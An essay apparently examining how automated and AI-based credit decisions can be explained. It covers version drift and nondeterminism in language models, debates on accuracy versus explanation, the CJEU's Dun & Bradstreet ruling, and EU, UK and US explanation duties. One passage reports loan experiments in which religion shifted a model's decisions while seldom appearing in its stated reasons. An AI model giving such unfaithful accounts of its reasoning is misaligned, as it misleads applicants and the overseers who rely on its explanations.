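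Changes between model versions can be small overall and still matter to individuals. Han ran 32 financial cases through four releases of Claude Opus over 185 days. The first two releases agreed on every case, and the third and fourth each differed from the first on about three. These were different cases each time, so a bank that knew only the overall rate of agreement could not tell which of its past decisions to review.

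Changes outside the model's weights can also alter a system's behavior. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding assistant in spring 2026 to three such changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep replies short. Scores on one evaluation fell by 3% after the company added that instruction, although it had tested the change for weeks beforehand without noticing any loss.

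Even the date and the model's name may not identify what handled a particular request. During infrastructure faults in 2025, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to wrongly configured servers. This affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, and the company's own evaluations failed to reveal the problem. A test of a model through its programming interface may also not describe the chat product, or vice versa. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found dramatic differences between the two for the same OpenAI model.

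*Auditing a Moving Target* recommends a version record for every response and a new audit whenever the model changes. For US government agencies, Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a dossier on each system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. Under this proposal, an update that effectively changes the rule would also require a new legal process. Dropping the missed-payment rule would presumably qualify, but it's harder to say whether a new instruction to write shorter replies would. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* suggests the simpler precaution of keeping a fixed set of questions and recording the model's answers, so that a later change in the answers reveals a change in the system.

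### When one version gives different answers

A language model can also give different answers to the same question on the same day. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) describes five runs in which Claude Opus 5.5 checked whether a study of blood glucose meters had used enough meters and measurements. Two runs reached opposite conclusions and cited different studies in the same document. The other three reported that the answer could not be determined. Anyone who saw only one of these replies would have had no reason to suspect that the others differed.

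Some of this variation is deliberate randomness, but answers can still vary at a temperature of 0, when the model always chooses the most probable word. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds this to 1,010.

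Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order of addition changes. Servers process several customers' requests together, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is processing. A model's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same explanation and notes that a difference in the last digit matters when the two best words have nearly equal scores.

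The test that produced 80 different answers from 1,000 runs used a prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further from there. When Thinking Machines made the order of addition independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this change increased the time for a batch of work from 26 seconds to 42.

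A lender can make this change on its own servers but may not be able to on a provider's. Han found that Claude Opus 5 no longer accepts a temperature setting. In 960 runs at the default settings, the model departed from its usual verdict once, when it referred a credit application that it otherwise approved, citing a single late payment. One case is too few to establish a rate, but the reason was plausible, and a reviewer who saw only that run would probably have accepted it.

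Decisions in borderline cases are the most likely to change between runs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) ran one logged version of a judging model on the same cases five times. On one set of answers, about 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and in all of these the model's average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 threshold. An honest explanation of such a verdict should mention how close it was to the threshold. If a model refuses an applicant in seven runs out of ten, chance is part of the reason for the refusal, along with the facts the model cites.

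Repeatability doesn't guarantee a good explanation either. Han passed eight possible money-laundering cases through chains of AI agents. A single agent cleared some and escalated others, but a chain of forty escalated all eight. When a system treats every case alike, its results are easy to reproduce because they no longer depend on the facts of the case.

### Does tested accuracy make explanation unnecessary?

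Some philosophers argue that good test results are enough. Buijsman (2026) sets out their arguments in *Accuracy is not all you need!*. Alex London compares AI with well-tested treatments that nobody can fully explain. He argued in 2019 that where causes are poorly understood, it would be wrong to prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one, because patients would suffer from missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors may rely on a system if a reliable process produced its results and experts accept that the evidence is relevant. A system that claimed to detect criminals from their faces would fail the second condition even if it did well in a test. Maya Krishnan adds that people can find discrimination by comparing results across groups, without explaining the model.

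Buijsman replies that people often make the final decision using a model's output, and may use an accurate model badly. In one study, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In another study, 181 recruiters did worse with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort when the system was better.

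These studies show that a model's accuracy can be a poor guide to the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. They provide less support for explanations. Buijsman acknowledges that in most experiments, giving people attribution scores or counterfactuals brought little or no improvement, although explanations designed for the task did better in a few studies. This reply is also weak where nobody reviews the model's output, as with version 1.

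The need to correct mistakes is a stronger reply for our applicant. The 200-case test gives an estimate that 15% of such refusals are wrong, but the applicant can't learn from it whether theirs is one of them. A person can dispute a false entry after seeing the file, but they can't dispute the reasoning without knowing what it was. Buijsman also cites the moral arguments for a right to explanation, which would apply even if explanations never improved the results.

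London's comparison with medicine has limits too. A drug remains the same compound after its trial, but a hosted model may change under the same name, and its test results then apply to a version the lender no longer uses. Doctors can also often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, while a lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. London's argument also concerns cases where an explanation would reduce accuracy. Version 1 is already readable, so its lender would gain no accuracy by withholding the reason.

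Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these difficulties, an argument based only on results can't rule it out. The proposed compromise is to use such systems where a person can still explain the final decision without them. For example, a language model could search bank statements for possible errors, and an underwriter could check what it found and decide on the loan. The underwriter could then give reasons without explaining the language model, though someone would still have to test whether those reasons decided the case.

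## What the law accepts as an explanation

The European Union's fullest legal guidance on how much a person must say when explaining a decision is a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). The case concerned a phone contract costing 10 euros a month.

### The 10-euro phone contract

According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer known as CK. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had automatically assessed her as insufficiently creditworthy.

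CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The company went to court and argued that, because of a trade secret, it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It had sent her a score and stated that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

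CK had won, but Dun & Bradstreet sent her nothing more. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused on the ground that the company had met its duty. She then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit, although the actual assessment had rated her unable to pay 10 euros a month.

Dun & Bradstreet's phrase "equal weight" would have explained little even if it had been true, because a lender could truthfully use it about three different loan models. Version 1 treats a steady income and a clean payment record alike. So do the one-fact model, which approves people with exactly one of the two, and the lenient model, which refuses only people with neither.

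### What the Court required

The Vienna court asked the CJEU what information counts as meaningful. The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" when a company used their data to reach a particular result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must also be concise, easy to find and easy to understand.

The Court began with the wording, which varies among the EU's languages. The Dutch and Portuguese texts stress that the information should be useful, the Romanian that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it should be important. The English and German words can mean both that it is intelligible and has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. For "logic", the Czech and Polish texts use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles".

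The judges then reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to make full use of their GDPR rights to give their view of it and contest it. The Court concluded that the GDPR contains a genuine right to an explanation. Scholars had disagreed about this because, as Górski points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026), the regulation mentions an explanation only in a recital, which is part of its introductory text, and not in its binding articles.

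The Court ruled that a company can't satisfy its duty to explain just by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for giving no explanation.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, in which the company tells CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Our lender could tell the applicant that both changes together would have led to approval, but to describe the principles it actually applied, it should add that neither change alone would have been enough.

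Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had required companies to disclose only the weights they used across all cases, not what counted in the individual case. That is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's ruling, which requires the explanation to also cover the result of the decision about that person. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must likewise be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

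### Trade secrets and the expert's list

The Vienna court had appointed an expert, who concluded that Dun & Bradstreet had to give CK at least:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

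The CJEU described what an explanation must achieve rather than adopting this list, and left the Vienna court to apply that standard. Giving the formula alone would not be enough, but the judges did not hold that a company may always withhold it.

A trade secret does not entitle a company to refuse outright to explain a decision. If Dun & Bradstreet believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much CK may see. An Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules this out, because the authority or court must balance the interests in each case.

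### How could the customer check the answer?

The Vienna court had also asked whether the information must be complete enough for CK to check its accuracy. It warned that otherwise any company could supply false information and the right would be useless.

The CJEU answered only part of this question. CK can check her personal data under the general right of access. If Dun & Bradstreet did not send her the profile it made for the phone operator, she can demand it. If that profile differs from the one she received, the company must explain how it produced the real one. But the Court gave her no way to test for herself whether the new explanation is true.

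The expert's list might have given the applicant an explanation. Suppose the lender had to disclose a year of scores, along with whether each person had a steady income and whether they had missed a payment. All four combinations would probably appear, and the applicant could see that only people with a steady income and no missed payment had passed. The one-fact model and the lenient model would have produced different lists. The disadvantage is that the list consists of other people's data.

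Under the judgment, public bodies will do most of the checking. The GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need from a company, including any it withholds from the customer. This can meet the condition that someone other than the giver can check an explanation, but only if an authority looks closely enough. CK's case is discouraging, since the City of Vienna accepted information that contradicted the decision. The CJEU's ruling came more than five years after her first victory, and it only interpreted the law, leaving the Vienna court to decide the dispute.

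### Five legal standards

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU widened this category in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. AlgoSoc explains that a decision now counts if a fully automated part of it plays a determining role. A credit agency's score can therefore be an automated decision even when another company sends the refusal.

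Other laws cover different decisions and demand different answers:

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person must receive | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but with little effect so far |
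| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects | National laws due to apply from 20 November 2026 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | In force since February 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation | Refusals of credit, whoever or whatever made them | The specific principal reasons | In force since the 1970s |

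*Article 86* of the AI Act (official text from the AI Act Service Desk) entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Because this covers more than the model, a lender would have to tell an applicant whether the score decided the application or an underwriter could override it. Recital 171, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights.

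It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) says the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and this summer's amendments did not change Article 86. But they postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk, and the logging duty, to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. A document from the Council of the EU, written while the delay was still a proposal, concluded that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, even though Article 86 may already apply. Someone who wants an explanation now could argue that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which already lists the relevant uses.

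Under the amended Article 111, available on EUR-Lex, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules apply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private lender that installed a high-risk system this year and never altered it might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

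Article 86 also applies only "to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski infers that it does not apply to credit scoring, which the Consumer Credit Directive covers. The words "to the extent" could also be read more narrowly, so that a lender would still owe anything that Article 86 requires and the other laws do not. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants official guidelines on how these laws fit together. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) also recommends that organisations provide explanations without waiting for a request.

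Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is easier to invoke than the GDPR, because automated processing only has to be involved in the credit assessment. A bank can't avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve each result. Górski argues that it is still unclear what the explanation must contain, since the directive's word "logic" could mean anything from a statement that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas. The GDPR uses very similar wording, so the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling will probably influence how courts read the directive.

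The directive also limits lenders to relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. An explanation that reveals the inputs therefore helps an applicant object to any that the lender should not have used.

The UK's Article 22C is the least specific of the five. It requires organisations to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It does not list what the information must contain, so a careless lender might argue that "Your application did not meet our criteria" is information about the decision. The UK has also kept the older right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The CJEU's 2025 interpretation of that phrase does not bind UK courts, but they may take it into account.

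In the United States, lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing an applicant, and "did not meet our criteria" or "the algorithm scored you 0" is not enough. The official commentary on this rule requires the reasons to be faithful to the decision even when they seem implausible. A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors the system actually scored, and it must disclose a principal factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

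The American rule requires lenders to say less about how the reasons combine. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone. Our lender could write "no steady income; missed payment" without adding that either alone was enough. The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants. As with the background for SHAP values, this choice can change which factor ranks first.

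In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew 67 guidance documents on consumer finance. The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from a statute and from a regulation the CFPB is responsible for.

### Do technical methods meet these duties?

None of the five laws names LIME, SHAP or any other method, so lawyers and computer scientists have tried to determine which would be acceptable. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements from several areas of European and German law, including data protection, product liability and fiduciary duties (obligations to act in someone else's interest). They found that each area requires explanations with different properties. Existing methods did not fully meet the requirements of any area, and fell short especially on correctness and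 on indicating how confident one can be in the explanation.

Legal experts reached no clearer verdict when they looked at examples. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) used a questionnaire and interviews to study how legal scholars judged the output of current explanation methods. The scholars' attitudes ranged from sceptical to optimistic, and the study could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. It also found that the scholars may have lacked some knowledge of the explanations' technical properties. This matters because a lawyer who judges a list of attribution scores by reading it is mostly judging whether it seems plausible.

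In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), a legal expert grouped the Act's duties by who receives an explanation and what it has to explain. For each duty, the researchers then recorded whether faithfulness, robustness and a given level of complexity are mandatory, desirable or left open, and ranked explanation methods accordingly. The ranking could help a company rule out unsuitable methods, but it can't establish that a particular explanation is adequate, because how much a method reveals also depends on the model.

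The bioethicist Peter Douglas argues in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that post hoc methods only approximate a complex model's reasoning, so people can't rely on them to identify or overturn unfair decisions. Douglas concludes that the right to an explanation is feasible only for interpretable models, and that the law should restrict fully automated decisions to those. Douglas would also forbid automating predictions that depend on what a person will choose to do, such as whether they will repay a car loan.

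The first argument is persuasive about attribution scores, but it does not apply to every post hoc explanation. If a lender changes an applicant's data and reruns the model version that made the decision, the new result is the model's real output. The CJEU suggested providing this kind of information. But a few such results don't amount to the principles that a large model applied, so Douglas's objection still largely holds when a lender offers them as a complete explanation.

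### Should the law ask for a justification instead?

Górski thinks that those seeking better technical explanations misunderstand what consumers need. The methods arose to help developers, and their output means little to most other people. In earlier research by Górski and others, even lawyers did not know how to interpret texts in which software had highlighted the most important words. A bank that sends such material to a customer may formally comply with the law without helping the customer to act, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

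The proposed remedy relies on distinguishing how someone reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) from the reasons they can offer for it (the context of justification). A judge's written reasons, for example, have to set out the facts, cite the law and connect them in an argument. A judge who consults an expert can't just write that the expert decided the matter, and Górski believes that a bank likewise shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score.

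Similarly, under guidelines that the European Data Protection Board endorses, an organisation should tell people, among other things, what categories of data it used, why it considers them relevant, and how it built the profile and used it in the decision. Górski also reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for automated decisions.

Górski's argument has considerable merit, because an explanation of the formula leaves out why the lender chose it. The proposal is also less radical than the paper's title suggests. Górski interprets the right to explanation as covering both a technical explanation and a legal justification, but treats the justification as the proper standard.

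A justification becomes dangerous when it no longer depends on how the decision was made. Górski acknowledges that bias or intuition may influence a judge's decision without appearing in the written reasons. Appeals are a partial safeguard, because a higher court can reverse a judgment that the written reasons don't support. A refused borrower seldom has a comparable safeguard. If a lender's language model refuses an applicant because of religion and the letter cites the lack of a steady income, the letter may be flawless as a justification, but it leaves out the fact the applicant most needs to contest the refusal. In the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, religion shifted a model's decisions but seldom appeared among its stated reasons.

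*Loomis v. Wisconsin*, an American case that Górski mentions, concerned COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The courts accepted that the program's workings could remain secret where there was a separate rationale for the decision. That rationale fully explains the decision only if it would have been the same without the program's score. If the score changed the decision, the offender has been given a justification that doesn't explain why the decision was made.

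In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the CJEU requires an explanation to give the principles "actually applied", which a justification alone may not contain. CK had already received an account that was easy to understand and consistent with a very good credit rating, but it was false, and better writing would not have corrected it.

Górski suggests that language models could write justifications using the facts of the case and the output of technical methods, but concedes that such texts may be "seemingly convincing" while containing invented facts. *The Case Against Explainability* warns more generally that people and machines could use explanations to manipulate those who receive them. The proposed safeguard is a layer of logical rules that express what experts know about how the scoring system works. Those rules would have to describe the version that made the decision. Rules written for version 2 would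 give our applicant a coherent justification that left out the missed payment.
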